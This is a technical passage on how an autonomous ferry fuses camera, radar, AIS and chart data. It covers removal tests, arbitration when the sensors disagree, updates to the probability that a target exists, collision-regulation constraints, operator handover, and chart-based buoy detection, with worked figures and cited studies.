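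Published studies don't yet show which approach is more accurate, because they use different waters, ranges and scores. Training data is easier to obtain for late fusion, since engineers can train the camera detector on images alone. Liu and colleagues raised their detector's average precision from 58% to 91% by retraining it on a separate collection of ship images, with no radar data. A learned fusion network needs simultaneous recordings of the same scene from both sensors. Shi and colleagues report that the problems with public radar–camera datasets include limited scale and imprecise calibration, and Bosma had only 206 image–radar pairs for training.

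Late fusion is also easier to trace. If the ferry fails to report the motorboat, an engineer can check whether the detector drew a box, whether an echo crossed the threshold, and whether the gate rejected that echo. Dagdilelis and colleagues offer attention maps, which show the parts of each image that most influenced a result. The maps can show that the network used the right part of the image, but not whether it would have found the boat from one sensor alone.

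### Tests with a sensor removed

In late fusion, a sensor can be removed by leaving out its detections. Autoferry's *Maritime Sensor Fusion Benchmark Dataset* includes detections from radar, lidar, daylight cameras and infrared cameras, along with the targets' true positions, so anyone can run a tracker with and without the radar. The milliAmpere study tested its sensors singly and combined, and concluded that no single sensor could be relied on across its two environments.

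Liu and colleagues simulated the loss of AIS or radar in NavEYE. The ship's estimated position jumped by 210 m when AIS disappeared and the system switched straight to radar, and by 62 m when radar disappeared. Blending in a continuation of the old fused track with a weight of e^(−0.5t) reduced these jumps to 23 m and 22 m. If t is in seconds, the old track's weight falls below 1% after about nine seconds, and the position then comes almost entirely from the remaining sensor.

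The test measured how smoothly a known track continued, not whether NavEYE would still detect a new ship. The smoothing also removes useful information. A jump of 210 m means the radar's position was already that far from the fused one, a disagreement the system could have flagged before AIS failed. NavEYE's recordings contain no fog, rain or strong backlight, so they don't show what happens when the camera fails.

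A proper removal test for learned fusion blanks or corrupts one input of a finished network. The Danish table instead compares versions built for different sets of sensors. A network trained on both cameras and lidar may fail when lidar stops, even if one trained on cameras alone works without it. Neither Dagdilelis and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report a removal test of this kind.

### Keeping an independent radar result

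A fused network can come to rely on one sensor if that sensor alone detects most boats in the training data. Suppose the network adds a camera score and a radar score and converts the sum into a probability p that a boat is present. With an ordinary logarithmic loss, the training signal that reaches the radar score from a real boat is proportional to 1 − p. If the camera alone brings p to 0.98, the signal is 0.02, compared with 0.5 when p is 0.5. Focal loss makes it smaller still. In clear daylight recordings the camera detects most boats easily, so training on them does little to improve how the network interprets weak radar echoes.

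A network that fuses camera and radar data may report a boat with high confidence, but its output does not show whether the radar data contributed. Although the ship carries two different kinds of sensor, it has no separate camera or radar detections to check the network's result against, so no radar detection can contradict the network when it reports nothing.

One way to make a fused network less dependent on any single sensor is to hide sensors at random during training. Bosma describes a technique called BlackIn, from an earlier network, that blanks the camera image in some training examples so that the network has to use radar. Dagdilelis and colleagues also black out one or more sensors at random. This should make a network more robust when a sensor fails completely, but it doesn't prepare the network for a fogged lens or a misaligned camera, which still delivers a picture. The ship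 could also run a network trained this way a second time with the camera blanked and compare the two outputs. That would take extra computing, and the radar-only output would need its own accuracy tests.

Another option is to give each encoder its own detection head and add their losses. The radar encoder then has to learn to find boats by itself, however well the camera does. This works only if the radar data stay separate up to that head. Bosma's most elaborate network mixes radar into the image at the input, so a head there would have no radar-only features to use. Separate heads can also make the same errors if they learn from the same labels.

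The most direct solution is to keep a classical radar tracker running beside the network, because its failures don't depend on the network's training data. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* cites similar designs for road systems, which keep three outputs or three filters so that tracking continues when one sensor fails. The radar tracks stay independent only if the fused detections don't start, move or delete them.

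Late fusion also needs a separate tracker that receives only radar data. In a multi-sensor JIPDA tracker, camera boxes and radar echoes update one shared track. A wrong camera match can move that track and its gate. The true radar echo may then fall outside the gate, so the tracker treats it as clutter or a new object instead of as evidence against the camera. The original echoes are still in the log, but without the separate tracker, the ship can't use them as a check during the voyage.

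## Deciding what to believe when the channels disagree

When a ferry keeps its camera and radar results separate, they will sometimes disagree. Its software then needs arbitration, a rule for deciding what to treat as true, because that decision determines what the ferry steers around. Channels can disagree about whether an object exists, where it is, or what it is, and a rule that works for one of these questions can fail on another.

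### Existence, position and class

Two channels disagree about existence when one reports an object and the other, covering the same water, reports nothing. A wrong decision can remove a real vessel from the ferry's traffic picture. The lack of an AIS signal from the motorboat is not such a disagreement, because the boat has no transmitter.

Two channels disagree about position when they report the same object in different places. Radar error grows with distance while AIS error stays roughly constant, and the position weights that Liu and colleagues chose for NavEYE reflect this. A gap of 100 m between the AIS and radar positions of a small vessel therefore means little at 5 km but a good deal at 500 m. If the gap is too wide for the matching gate, the software treats the reports as two objects, each reported by only one channel, and the disagreement is then about whether each object exists.

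Disagreements about class are usually less serious. The camera detector may label something a buoy while an AIS report from the same spot identifies a yacht, but both channels still show that something is there. Software can lose that agreement if it requires the classes to match. The road tracker in *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* checks that an object's category stays consistent when it links detections from frame to frame, which improves its matching. On the water, a strict check would break a track whenever the label switched between "boat" and "buoy". Speed settles some cases, since an object doing 12 knots is not a moored buoy. If the class is still unclear, it is safest to assume the object is a vessel that may move and may not give way.

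### Voting and ranking

The simplest ways for the ferry to decide whether an object exists are to accept any channel's report, require reports from two channels, take a majority vote, or rank the channels and follow the highest-ranked one. The table below assumes that each channel misses 10% of the vessels within its coverage and falsely reports a vessel in 2% of the empty places it checks. It also assumes that the channels fail independently, which is not true when fog or another shared cause affects several of them.

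| Rule | Container ship missed | Motorboat missed | False alarm in an empty place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any report | 0.1% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Require two reports | 2.8% | 19% | 0.12% |
| Follow the camera only | 10% | 10% | 2% |

The container ship has three channels (camera, radar and AIS) and the motorboat has two, so for both a majority vote gives the same results as requiring two reports. A majority vote is stricter only when there is a fourth channel, such as the chart for a buoy with a transmitter, because it then requires three reports.

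Requiring two reports reduces false alarms but makes the ferry worse at finding small boats. It almost doubles the chance of missing the motorboat compared with using the camera alone, because the ferry now misses the boat whenever either the camera or the radar does. If the software instead ranks the sources with AIS first, and doesn't move down the list when AIS has no coverage, the ferry misses every boat without a transmitter.

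All these rules are in use in some form. NavEYE passes on a radar-only or AIS-only target when the other source is missing, which amounts to accepting either. The IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for integrated navigation systems (INS)*, which covers bridge systems that combine data from several instruments, contains the other two rules. In automatic mode, the system selects the most suitable source available, which is a ranking. It should also verify data by comparing at least two independent sources where it has them. If that check fails or isn't possible, the system should give a warning and keep the data out of automatic control.

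The rule is sensible for the ferry's own heading or speed, since a wrong value could steer it off course. Discarding a doubtful heading takes the autopilot out of use, but a crew member can take over. Applied literally to obstacles, however, the rule would forbid automatic avoidance of a motorboat that only the radar had detected, leaving the ferry heading for it.

If the ferry accepted every report, false alarms could cause large, unnecessary manoeuvres. Under Rule 8 of the collision regulations, reprinted in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022), a change of course or speed must be large enough for other vessels to notice readily, and crews should avoid a succession of small changes. The ferry therefore can't respond to a doubtful camera detection with a slight turn. If it turns 30 degrees at 15 knots and holds the new course for three minutes,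 it ends up about 700 m to one side of its planned track. That could take it past the buoy that marks the edge of the deep water, or across the bow of the container ship.

Under Rule 8, a course change should also not lead to another close-quarters situation. The IMO's code for autonomous ships has a similar provision that avoiding action should not create another situation with intolerable risk. The code is voluntary and written for cargo ships, so for a ferry it is only guidance.

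### Updating an existence probability

Voting gives every non-detection the same weight, although a camera detecting nothing 1 km away is much stronger evidence that no ship is there on a clear day than in fog. A tracker can account for this through the track's existence probability, r.

Suppose the camera looks at the place where the radar has a track and detects nothing. As *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams* (2026) puts it in deriving the update for teams of robots, the target is either absent, or present but missed. The first possibility has probability 1 − r. The second has probability r(1 − P), where P is the chance that the camera would have detected a real object there. The new existence probability is the second possibility's share of the total:

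r′ = r(1 − P) / (1 − rP)

With r = 0.9 and P = 0.9, one miss lowers r to 0.09/0.19, or 0.47. In fog the correct P might be 0.2, and one miss then lowers r only to 0.72/0.82, or 0.88. The calculation is easier to follow in odds, r/(1 − r), because each miss multiplies the odds by 1 − P.

| Camera misses in a row | r if P = 0.9 | r if P = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
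| 3 | 0.009 | 0.82 |

If the system keeps using P = 0.9 after fog sets in, three misses between radar updates reduce r to below 0.01. Many trackers would delete the track at that point, although the ship is real and the radar has just detected it.

At P = 0.9, the next radar echo does not make up for the camera's misses. *AMR-Pose* (2026), which tracks lights on underwater vehicles, gives the matching update after a detection. In odds form, it multiplies the odds by P_D × N / λ, the factor that JIPDA gives a track with an echo. With the radar figures used earlier for the motorboat and the buoy, this factor is about 8 for an echo exactly where the tracker predicted it. Three camera misses at P = 0.9 multiply the odds by 0.001. Together, the echo and the misses reduce the odds from 9 to 0.07 over one turn of the antenna, and the odds keep falling with every turn even if the radar detects the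 ship each time. With P = 0.2, the three misses multiply the odds by only 0.51, so the echo outweighs them and r rises to 0.97.

Even with the correct P, the software can get r wrong if it treats every frame as independent evidence. A camera running at ten frames a second takes 25 frames during a 2.5-second turn of the antenna. If the ship appears in none of them, applying P = 0.2 to each frame takes r from 0.9 to 0.03. But the fog that hid the ship in the first frame also hides it in the other 24, so all 25 provide little more evidence than one.

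The same is true of a boat that is missing from the detector's training images. One remedy is to apply the update once per turn, with a P measured for the whole run of frames. AMR-Pose instead leaves the existence probability unchanged after a miss, apart from a fixed survival factor applied to every frame. This keeps the tracker from quickly dropping a ship in fog, but it also makes the tracker slow to remove a false radar track when the camera has a clear view of empty water.

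Some maritime trackers add a second probability, that an existing object is currently visible to the sensor. *Sensor Combinations in Heterogeneous Multi-sensor Fusion for Maritime Target Tracking* (2019) uses both probabilities to combine lidar, radar, and daylight and infrared cameras. *Multitarget Tracking with Multiple Models and Visibility* (2021) tests a similar tracker on two sets of radar data from collision-avoidance experiments. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ship is invisible to the camera throughout the fog. Three misses at P = 0.9 then lower r to 0.48 instead of 0.009, and further misses never take it below 0.47, because the ship may be present but invisible.

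The arbitration rule depends on a realistic value for P. A ten-metre motorboat seen from the side is about 33 pixels wide at 1 km in the ferry's camera, 17 at 2 km and 7 at 5 km, so P should fall with distance even in perfect weather. P also depends on light, spray and the type of boat. Engineers have to measure it in trials before they can decide how much weight the rule should give to the camera detecting nothing.

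*Continuous-discrete multiple target tracking with out-of-sequence measurements* (2021) deals with sensor data that arrive late. Its update lowers the detection probability, P, to account for the chance that the object had not yet appeared when the sensor took the measurement. An old image that doesn't show the object therefore counts less against a new track.

### Two coastal radars and AIS over 7.5 hours

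Gaglione, Braca and colleagues (2021), in *Fusion of Sensor Measurements and Target-Provided Information in Multitarget Tracking*, applied existence probabilities to about 7.5 hours of data from the Italian coast. Two large shore-based high-frequency radars, one on the island of Palmaria near La Spezia and one near Pisa, measured distance, bearing and speed of approach. The tracker updated every 16.64 seconds. They set the tracker to use an 80% chance of each radar detecting a ship and an average of 15 false detections per radar at each update.

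The tracker gives every possible ship an existence probability and an identity. A ship that has never sent an AIS report has identity zero, whether it lacks a transmitter or hasn't transmitted yet. The tracker doesn't count missing reports as evidence against such a ship, so radar alone can maintain its track. If a report arrives and fits the track, the tracker permanently assigns the reported identity to the ship. The map of results shows ships with AIS as identified tracks and the others as anonymous ones. Gaglione and colleagues conclude that the lack of reports did not impede tracking.

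Their simulations tested a tracker that treats AIS as an ordinary sensor, so that a missing report counts as evidence that the ship isn't there. Nine simulated ships, six of them with AIS, crossed an area covered by two radars. The full method split each ship's path into an average of 2.45 tracks, compared with 3.64 for a tracker that used radar alone. Treating AIS as a third sensor with a detection probability of 0.9 gave 4.81, which is worse than having no AIS. Lowering the assumed probability to 0.25 reduced this to 3.67. This fits the fog example, since the tracker did worse with the higher assumed probability, although it also ignored the identities in the AIS reports, which are another useful clue.

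The scores from the real data are harder to interpret because AIS was both an input and the only reference for the true positions. The full method tracked AIS-equipped ships 99% of the time, compared with 82% for a version that processed each report as it arrived. But nobody counted how many ships without AIS the tracker missed, and a correct track of such a ship apparently counted as a false one. Gaglione and colleagues acknowledge that no definite conclusions follow. The experiment shows that the method can track ships without AIS, but not how reliably.

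Gaglione, Braca and colleagues (2024) tested their method in conditions closer to the ferry's in *Comments on “Variations of Joint Integrated Data Association with Radar and Target-Provided Measurements”*. They compared it with a JIPDA tracker that has a visibility state, using a radar mounted on a semi-autonomous craft. The other vessels were a 30-metre ship that sent regular AIS reports and three fast inflatable boats, one of which sent a single report while the other two sent none. Again, there was no independent record of where the inflatable boats went.

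In one simulation, with nine ships whose paths cross, the JIPDA tracker lost some ships after the crossing. Its error score for missed ships was 532, against 395 for the other method, but its score for false tracks was lower, at 138 against 272. In another simulation, with five manoeuvring ships, JIPDA did better on both counts. A designer therefore has to compare trackers in the kind of traffic the ferry will meet.

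### Persistence and the cost of being wrong

Waiting for repeated reports removes many false alarms, since sun glint and wave echoes often disappear within seconds. A conventional ship's radar has to keep tracking a target that shows clearly on five of ten consecutive antenna turns. If the radar has an independent 80% chance of detecting a boat on each turn, it detects the boat fewer than five times in only 0.6% of ten-turn periods. If the chance is 50%, that figure rises to 38%. Ten turns also take about 25 seconds, during which a motorboat closing at 30 knots covers nearly 400 m.

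A tracker that estimates the probability that a target exists can use two thresholds to keep its tracks stable. *A Message Passing Approach for Multiple Maneuvering Target Tracking* (2019) uses a closely related probability, that the target is visible. It confirms a track when this probability rises above one threshold and ends the track when the probability falls below another. If the second threshold is well below the first, a single missed detection can't make a ship disappear from the picture and then reappear.

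Choosing the thresholds requires a judgement about costs. Suppose a track is on a collision course with the ferry. Let L be the loss if the ferry ignores a real vessel and M the cost of manoeuvring for nothing. Acting is better on average when rL is greater than (1 − r)M, or

r > M / (M + L)

If a collision is a thousand times as bad as a needless turn, the ferry should act once r exceeds 0.1%. The ship that the tracker dropped in fog still had an r of 0.9%, nine times that threshold. In a narrow channel, a sharp turn could put the ferry aground, so a collision may be only 20 times as bad as a needless turn, and the threshold rises to about 5%.

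Both values are far below the confirmation thresholds in the coastal experiment, which were 0.95 in the simulations and 0.99 for the real data. Such high thresholds suit a surveillance operator who wants an uncluttered map. A collision-avoidance system that waited for 0.99 would not act on a track with a 90% chance of being a ship.

If the ferry turned whenever the probability passed a threshold of 0.1%, it would keep turning for wave clutter. The software can respond to a faint track with less disruption by keeping it in memory and pointing a zoom camera at it. Slowing down is moderately disruptive but also gives the sensors more time. The large turn can then wait until r is higher or the distance is shorter. For this to work, the tracker must not delete a track while its probability still justifies one of the less disruptive responses.

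The collision regulations support the same approach. Under Rule 7, a vessel that has any doubt about whether there is a risk of collision must assume that there is. The rule, as published on the legal website FindLaw, also forbids assumptions based on scanty information. The lack of a detection box in the camera image is scanty information, so the ferry cannot assume from it that the water is empty.

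### Four disagreements at sea

The table applies the rules to four common cases. It assumes that the third channel, where there is one, has nothing to add.

| Disagreement | Accept any | Require two | Radar ranked first | Existence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detection, no radar echo | Object | Nothing | Nothing | Depends on how well radar detects such a boat |
| Radar track, no camera detection | Object | Nothing | Object | Depends on distance and visibility |
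| AIS report, no radar or camera detection | Object | Nothing | Nothing | Falls quickly if the ship should be in view |
| AIS position far from radar track | Two objects | Nothing | One, at the radar position | Two tracks, each with its own probability |

If the camera detects a boat but the radar shows no echo, the detection may be glint, or a kayak or fibreglass hull that reflects little radar. A missing echo is strong evidence against a steel ship but weak evidence against these craft, so the tracker shouldn't use a large vessel's detection probability. A cautious navigator would look again through binoculars and keep clear in the meantime. At 2 km there is time for this, because even a boat closing at 30 knots comes only 150 m nearer in ten seconds. At 200 m the same boat is 13 seconds away, and the ferry has to treat the first convincing detection as real.

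A radar track without a camera detection calls for different treatment in fog and in clear weather. Under Rule 19, which the US Coast Guard's Navigation Center reprints, a vessel in restricted visibility that detects another by radar alone must determine whether a close-quarters situation is developing or a risk of collision exists. If so, it must take avoiding action in ample time, without waiting until it can see the other vessel. A system that required a camera detection before acting could not follow this rule.

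On a clear day at 1 km, the camera's failure to detect anything counts for more, and the track may come from clutter or another ship's wake. *Maritime Target Tracking with Exteroceptive Sensors and Target-Provided Information* (2024), a doctoral thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, found that modelling wakes in the tracker improved performance when wakes caused false alarms. A navigator would still watch the track for several turns of the radar antenna before dismissing it, since a low, dark hull can be hard to see against the waves.

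If AIS reports a ship that the other sensors don't detect, the ship may be behind a headland or out of their range. If the reported position is only 2 km away in open water, repeated misses soon rule out a large ship there. Starting from a probability r = 0.99 that the ship is there, one radar miss at detection probability P = 0.95 and one camera miss at P = 0.9 lower r to 0.33. A second, independent pair of misses lowers it below 0.01.

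But somebody sent the AIS message, and the most likely explanation is often a real ship reporting the wrong position. Both trackers that Gaglione and colleagues compared are based on the assumption that AIS produces no false alarms, and neither allows for deliberately false reports. The method in the Norwegian thesis instead checks the content of AIS messages against the ship's own sensors before relying on it. A cautious navigator would call the ship by radio, leave room around the reported position, and look elsewhere for an unidentified radar track that could be the missing vessel.

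Smaller offsets between AIS and radar are normal. A ship doing 14 knots travels 72 m in the ten seconds between reports, and its AIS antenna can be 100 m or more from the part of the hull that returns the strongest echo. An error of one degree in the ferry's heading also moves a radar position by 87 m at 5 km. If the offset is within the gate, the tracker can weight the two positions and combine them. An offset of a kilometre needs another approach, because the average would lie 500 m from both positions, where neither channel has detected anything.

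When a ferry's radar and AIS receiver place a container ship in different positions, conventional radar displays show two separate targets and raise no alarm. A rule that requires two reports does much worse, because only one channel supports each position and the rule therefore drops the ship entirely. A cautious navigator would use the radar track to avoid a collision, because radar directly measures the ship's position relative to the ferry. The navigator can still use the name in the AIS report to call the ship by radio. The ferry should plan a course that clears both positions until the call or another observation shows which is correct.

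### Handing over to a person

When software can't resolve a disagreement, it can pass the decision to an officer on board or an operator ashore. Under the IMO's code for autonomous ships, this person should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation and take control. The code also calls for an override that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it replaces.

There is often little time to decide. A motorboat 2 km away and closing at 30 knots arrives in 130 seconds. If the software tracks the boat for 25 seconds before raising the alarm and the operator needs a minute to understand the situation, 45 seconds remain for the turn. The alarm therefore has to depend on the time left as well as on r. The software can gather evidence on a doubtful track seven minutes away for a little longer, but a track two minutes away needs a decision at once. It is safer for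 the ferry to slow down when it raises the alarm than to hold its speed while it waits for an answer.

What the operator sees matters as much as the time. The IMO standard for integrated navigation systems calls for data to be marked with their source and the results of the checks. For the motorboat, the operator would need the camera image around the radar bearing, the radar track with its recent echoes, and the reason for the alarm. A single fused symbol would hide the disagreement that the operator has to settle. Conventional radars alert the crew when they lose a tracked target and mark its last position. An autonomous ferry should also alert the operator and mark the last position when it deletes a track on the camera's evidence.

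An operator ashore may be looking at the same camera image in which the detector missed a boat. In fog, the operator may not see the boat either, so their agreement with the detector adds little evidence that the water is clear. An officer on the bridge can look and listen directly, and both the officer and the operator can call other vessels by radio.

The operator may also not respond, or the link to shore may fail. The IMO code provides for fallback states, which are predefined conditions that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its planned limits. For the ferry, this could mean slowing down or holding position. Under the code, a fallback state should not itself cause intolerable risk, as stopping in front of the container ship would. The ferry may therefore need more than one fallback, and the choice would depend on every track around it, including the doubtful ones.

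## Electronic charts as a prior and a check

Software can use the fixed features listed in an electronic chart as a prior, to change what the detector or tracker treats as likely before it processes the sensor data. It can also use them as a check, by comparing them with what the camera or radar detected without the chart.

Suppose the camera picks up a faint smudge that is four times as likely if a buoy is there as if the water is empty. In open water, where the chance of a buoy might be 1%, the smudge raises it to 4%. At a charted buoy position, where the chance might be 95%, the same smudge raises it to 99%. Using the chart this way is sensible because it helps the ferry recognise the buoy earlier. But if the buoy has drifted away and the camera image is five times as likely with empty water as with a buoy, the software still puts the chance of a buoy at 79%. Comparing that result with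 the chart would show agreement, mostly because the calculation started from the chart-based 95%.

A chart entry can't be both the prior and the check for the same detection. A designer can keep both uses by first running the camera detector without the chart, recording whether it found a charted buoy, and only then adding the chart.

### Projecting the chart into the image

For either use, the software has to work out where a charted buoy should appear in the picture. It subtracts the ferry's position from the buoy's to get a distance d and a true bearing, then subtracts the ferry's heading to get the angle β from the camera's axis. For a level camera at height h with focal length f in pixels, the buoy's waterline should appear at

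x = f tan β (pixels from the image centre)

y = hf / (d cos β) (pixels below the horizon)

Pitch moves the horizon up or down the image and roll tilts it, so the software corrects for both. With the ferry's camera (h = 20 m, f ≈ 3,325), a buoy 1 km away and 10 degrees to the right should appear 586 pixels right of centre and 68 below the horizon.

The software uses the chart to calculate the point in the image where a buoy should appear. A heading error of one degree moves that point by 60 pixels, although a buoy two metres wide covers only about 7 pixels at 1 km. A sideways error of 10 m in the ferry's position moves the point by 34 pixels at 1 km and by about 170 at 200 m. The software therefore has to search a region around the expected point, and the region has to grow as the ferry gets closer.

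The same formulas give the shoreline's position in the image, so software can ignore detections on land. A boat in front of a beach overlaps the land behind it in the image, so the software has to check the bottom of the bounding box, where the hull meets the water, and not the centre.

### A network that starts from charted buoys

Kreis and Kiefer (2025), in *Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision*, built the prior into the detector. They started from DETR, a detector that normally has a fixed set of 100 or more learned "queries", each able to report one object. They replaced these with one query for each charted buoy in or near the camera's view, an average of 4.6 in their test video. A small network converts each buoy's distance and bearing into a query, and cross-attention gathers the relevant image features. For each query, the detector outputs a box and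 a score for whether the buoy is visible.

They compared this with two methods that run YOLOv7, a standard camera detector, and then use the chart. The ray-casting method draws a line from the camera through the bottom of each detection box to the sea surface, which it assumes is flat, and matches the resulting positions with charted buoys. The other method adds a distance output to YOLOv7 and calculates each position from distance and bearing. It also averages over successive frames and corrects the focal length and heading as it runs.

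The images came from rented boats on the US east coast. The training set had 6,257 images, the validation set had 1,052, and the test used a single video sequence.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray casting | 0.440 | 0.675 | 0.533 | 17.5 |
| YOLOv7 with distance | 0.826 | 0.890 | 0.857 | 18 |
| Chart queries, DETR | 0.859 | 0.869 | 0.864 | 31.3 |
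| Chart queries, RT-DETR (a faster variant of DETR) | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.893 | 22.8 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Ray casting did badly because its ranges are very sensitive to errors in pitch. The chart-query networks have a much smaller lead over YOLOv7 with distance, and a difference of 0.007 in F1 on one test video is weak evidence that they are better. YOLOv7 with distance also had the best recall of the four methods and did best on distant buoys. The chart-query networks had a clearer advantage in crowded scenes. In one example with many visible buoys and few charted ones, the chart-query network paired them correctly, while the YOLOv7 method failed to match one.

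A network of this kind can't replace the lookout. Every box it outputs corresponds to a chart entry, so it can't mark a motorboat. Kreis and Kiefer also left uncharted buoys unlabelled and treated them as negatives in training. That is right for matching, but it trains the network to ignore real buoys that aren't on the chart. The ferry would still need an ordinary detector for uncharted objects.

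### The 2026 vision-to-chart challenge

Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026) report a public competition on the same task in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*. Teams had 4,285 training and 904 validation images, and the organisers tested the entries on 924 private images.

The overall score is the plain average of F1 and mean IoU. IoU (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The Danish maps were scored with the same ratio, which is averaged here over the matched boxes. If a buoy is 8 pixels wide and a box of the same size lies 2 pixels to one side, they share 6 of 10 columns and the IoU is only 0.6.

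| Entry | Precision | Recall | F1 | Mean IoU | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD Korea Shipbuilding | 0.925 | 0.693 | 0.793 | 0.737 | 0.765 |
| Carrillo-Perez | 0.856 | 0.760 | 0.806 | 0.672 | 0.739 |
| Xidian University | 0.411 | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.371 | 0.383 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.314 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| IIT Tirupati and CAIR | 0.217 | 0.211 | 0.214 | 0.250 | 0.232 |

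*Improved Vision-to-Chart Buoy Association with Learned World-to-Image Projection* (Carrillo-Perez, 2026) describes the second-placed entry, which scored 0.7386. It keeps the chart-query design but gives each query an initial estimate of where the buoy appears in the image. A small separate network takes the buoy's distance, inverse distance and bearing, along with the ship's pitch, roll and heading, and predicts the pixel where the buoy meets the water. Inverse distance is a natural input because y in the projection formula is proportional to 1/d. The median error was 18.4 pixels in images 960 pixels wide, and one prediction in ten was off by more than 59 pixels. The predictions are accurate enough to guide the detector's search but not to mark the buoy. Carrillo-Perez warns that the waterline may be a poor target in rough seas, when waves or spray hide the buoy's base.

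The winning team estimated the skyline to correct for roll, projected each chart entry into a search region, and ran a detector on both the whole image and the regions. It won because its bounding boxes were tighter and it made fewer false matches, but it missed 31% of the buoys, while the runner-up missed 24%. The runner-up's method may be better for a ferry that mainly needs to know whether a buoy is there.

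Kiefer and colleagues conclude that explicit geometry of this kind is especially effective, but the gap to their baseline overstates its benefit. When Carrillo-Perez retrained the baseline design with the same settings as the new entry, it scored 0.719 on the validation images. Adding the predicted pixel raised the score by 0.027, to 0.746. Most of the rest of the gap probably came from better training. The winner's score also fell from 0.885 on validation to 0.765 on the test, so parts of its pipeline may have fitted the validation images too closely.

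### Charted buoys as a test of the camera

The ferry can use the chart to check the camera detector, because the chart lists objects that the camera ought to detect. Such a list is otherwise hard to get at sea. The software selects charted buoys that are within, say, 1 km, inside the field of view and not behind land or another ship. It then counts how many of them the detector finds without the chart, which gives a running estimate of recall. The software should read the chart's database rather than its display, because chart displays hide minor buoys when the user zooms out.

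Suppose the detector normally finds 95% of such buoys, and the software raises an alarm if it misses three or more of the last ten. If misses are independent, a healthy detector triggers the alarm in 1.2% of groups of ten. If recall has fallen to 70%, the alarm sounds 62% of the time, and if it has fallen to 50%, 94% of the time. Each buoy should count only once per passage, because repeated frames of the same buoy are not independent tests. A ship on a route with four buoys therefore needs three crossings to collect ten results, which is far too slow to catch a lens that has just fogged up.

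A miss may also be the chart's fault, and radar can often settle which it is:

| Camera at the charted position | Radar at the charted position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Echo | The buoy is there |
| No box | Echo | The camera missed the buoy |
| Box | No echo | The radar missed the buoy, or the box is another small object |
| No box | No echo | The buoy has gone, or both sensors missed it |

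All four rows hold only if the software correctly lines up the chart with what the sensors detect. In *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022), errors in the ship's own position and heading led to radar echoes being paired with the wrong charted buoys, so the method aligns the shoreline first.

Checking whether the detector finds charted buoys can reveal faults that affect the whole picture, such as a dirty lens, darkness or a misaligned camera. It provides very little evidence of how well the detector finds small boats. Buoys are upright, brightly painted and standard in shape, and the ferry passes the same ones every day, while a kayak is low and may be any colour. If the training images contained no kayaks, the detector could miss every kayak even if it found all the buoys on the route.

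In a thermal-camera contest at the same workshop, Kiefer and colleagues found that every method detected vessels more easily than navigational objects, whose median size was about 8 by 19 pixels. This doesn't show that buoys are a conservative test for small craft, because the vessel class covered vessels of every size. A detector's good score on ferries and cargo ships doesn't mean it will detect a kayak.

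### Errors in the chart

A charted buoy may have dragged its anchor, or the authorities may have moved it because a channel shifted. Kreis and Kiefer found that all their methods had trouble when a buoy lay far from its charted position, especially at close range. A 20 m displacement changes the bearing by about 1 degree at 1 km but 11 degrees at 100 m.

When a buoy drifts, its charted position is empty and an unexplained object appears somewhere else. Software that uses the chart as a strong prior can report the buoy at its old position and discard the real one as a false alarm. The discarded buoy is a steel obstacle, and the falsely reported one marks the edge of deep water in the wrong place.

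Hydrographic offices typically issue chart updates every week, and the ship then has to install them. The offices send urgent changes earlier as radio warnings, but software that reads only the chart will miss these. A buoy that disappeared yesterday can therefore stay on the ship's chart for a week or more.

Charts also include zones of confidence, which grade the underlying surveys. Positions should be accurate to about 20 m in zone A2, 50 m in zone B and 500 m in zone C, and are worse in zone D. These grades describe surveyed depths, so they don't cover errors in a buoy's position, and they are only a rough guide to the accuracy of the shoreline. But they vary too much for a single allowance for chart error to suit every coast, since 500 m on each side would fill a narrow fjord.

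Chart errors can also enter a camera detector through its training labels. Dagdilelis and colleagues placed their chart-based labels using the tug's satellite position and compass. If a buoy was 20 m from its charted position, its label was about seven map cells from the real buoy. A test that used the same chart would count it as an error if the network marked the buoy's true position.

### Land masks

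Land returns strong radar echoes, and a tracker that accepted them all would report many false vessels along the shore. Most systems therefore apply a land mask, which discards echoes from charted land and usually from a strip of water beside it. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) describes a small robotic craft that turns the chart into a grid of free and blocked cells and lays the radar picture over it. The Charles River had no official electronic chart, so the researchers approximated the land from satellite images.

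A mask that is too narrow can hide a boat, as can one that is too wide. According to *near land tracking* (2017), from the Norwegian collision-avoidance research project Autosea, map errors leave some land echoes outside the mask, and these start false tracks near the shore. When a real ship passes, the tracker may assign its echoes to one of the false tracks and never detect the ship.

An alternative is to keep every echo but set the tracker's expected density of false echoes higher near land. *Near-shore target tracking with clutter maps* (2018), a Norwegian master's thesis, addresses a common tracker's assumption that this density is the same everywhere. In the earlier radar example, with one false echo per kilometre, a well-placed echo multiplied the odds of a real object by about 8. With four per kilometre, it multiplies them by about 2. Three such echoes in a row then multiply the odds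 by about 8 instead of 512, so the tracker takes longer to confirm a boat near the beach but can still do so.

Larsen, Smestad and Haavardsholm (2024), in *Warpath ASV*, give the chart little weight. Their system, which runs on two unmanned craft of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, stores the logarithm of the odds of land against water for each map cell. It combines the evidence from chart, radar and lidar by adding their logarithms. The chart's values are close to zero, so the sensors soon outweigh it. If the chart gave odds of 2 to 1 for land and three turns of the radar each gave 3 to 1 for water, the chance of land would drop to 7%. An unrecognised object near the shore stays on the map as "not water", so the craft can avoid it without knowing what it is, but the map doesn't predict where the object will go.

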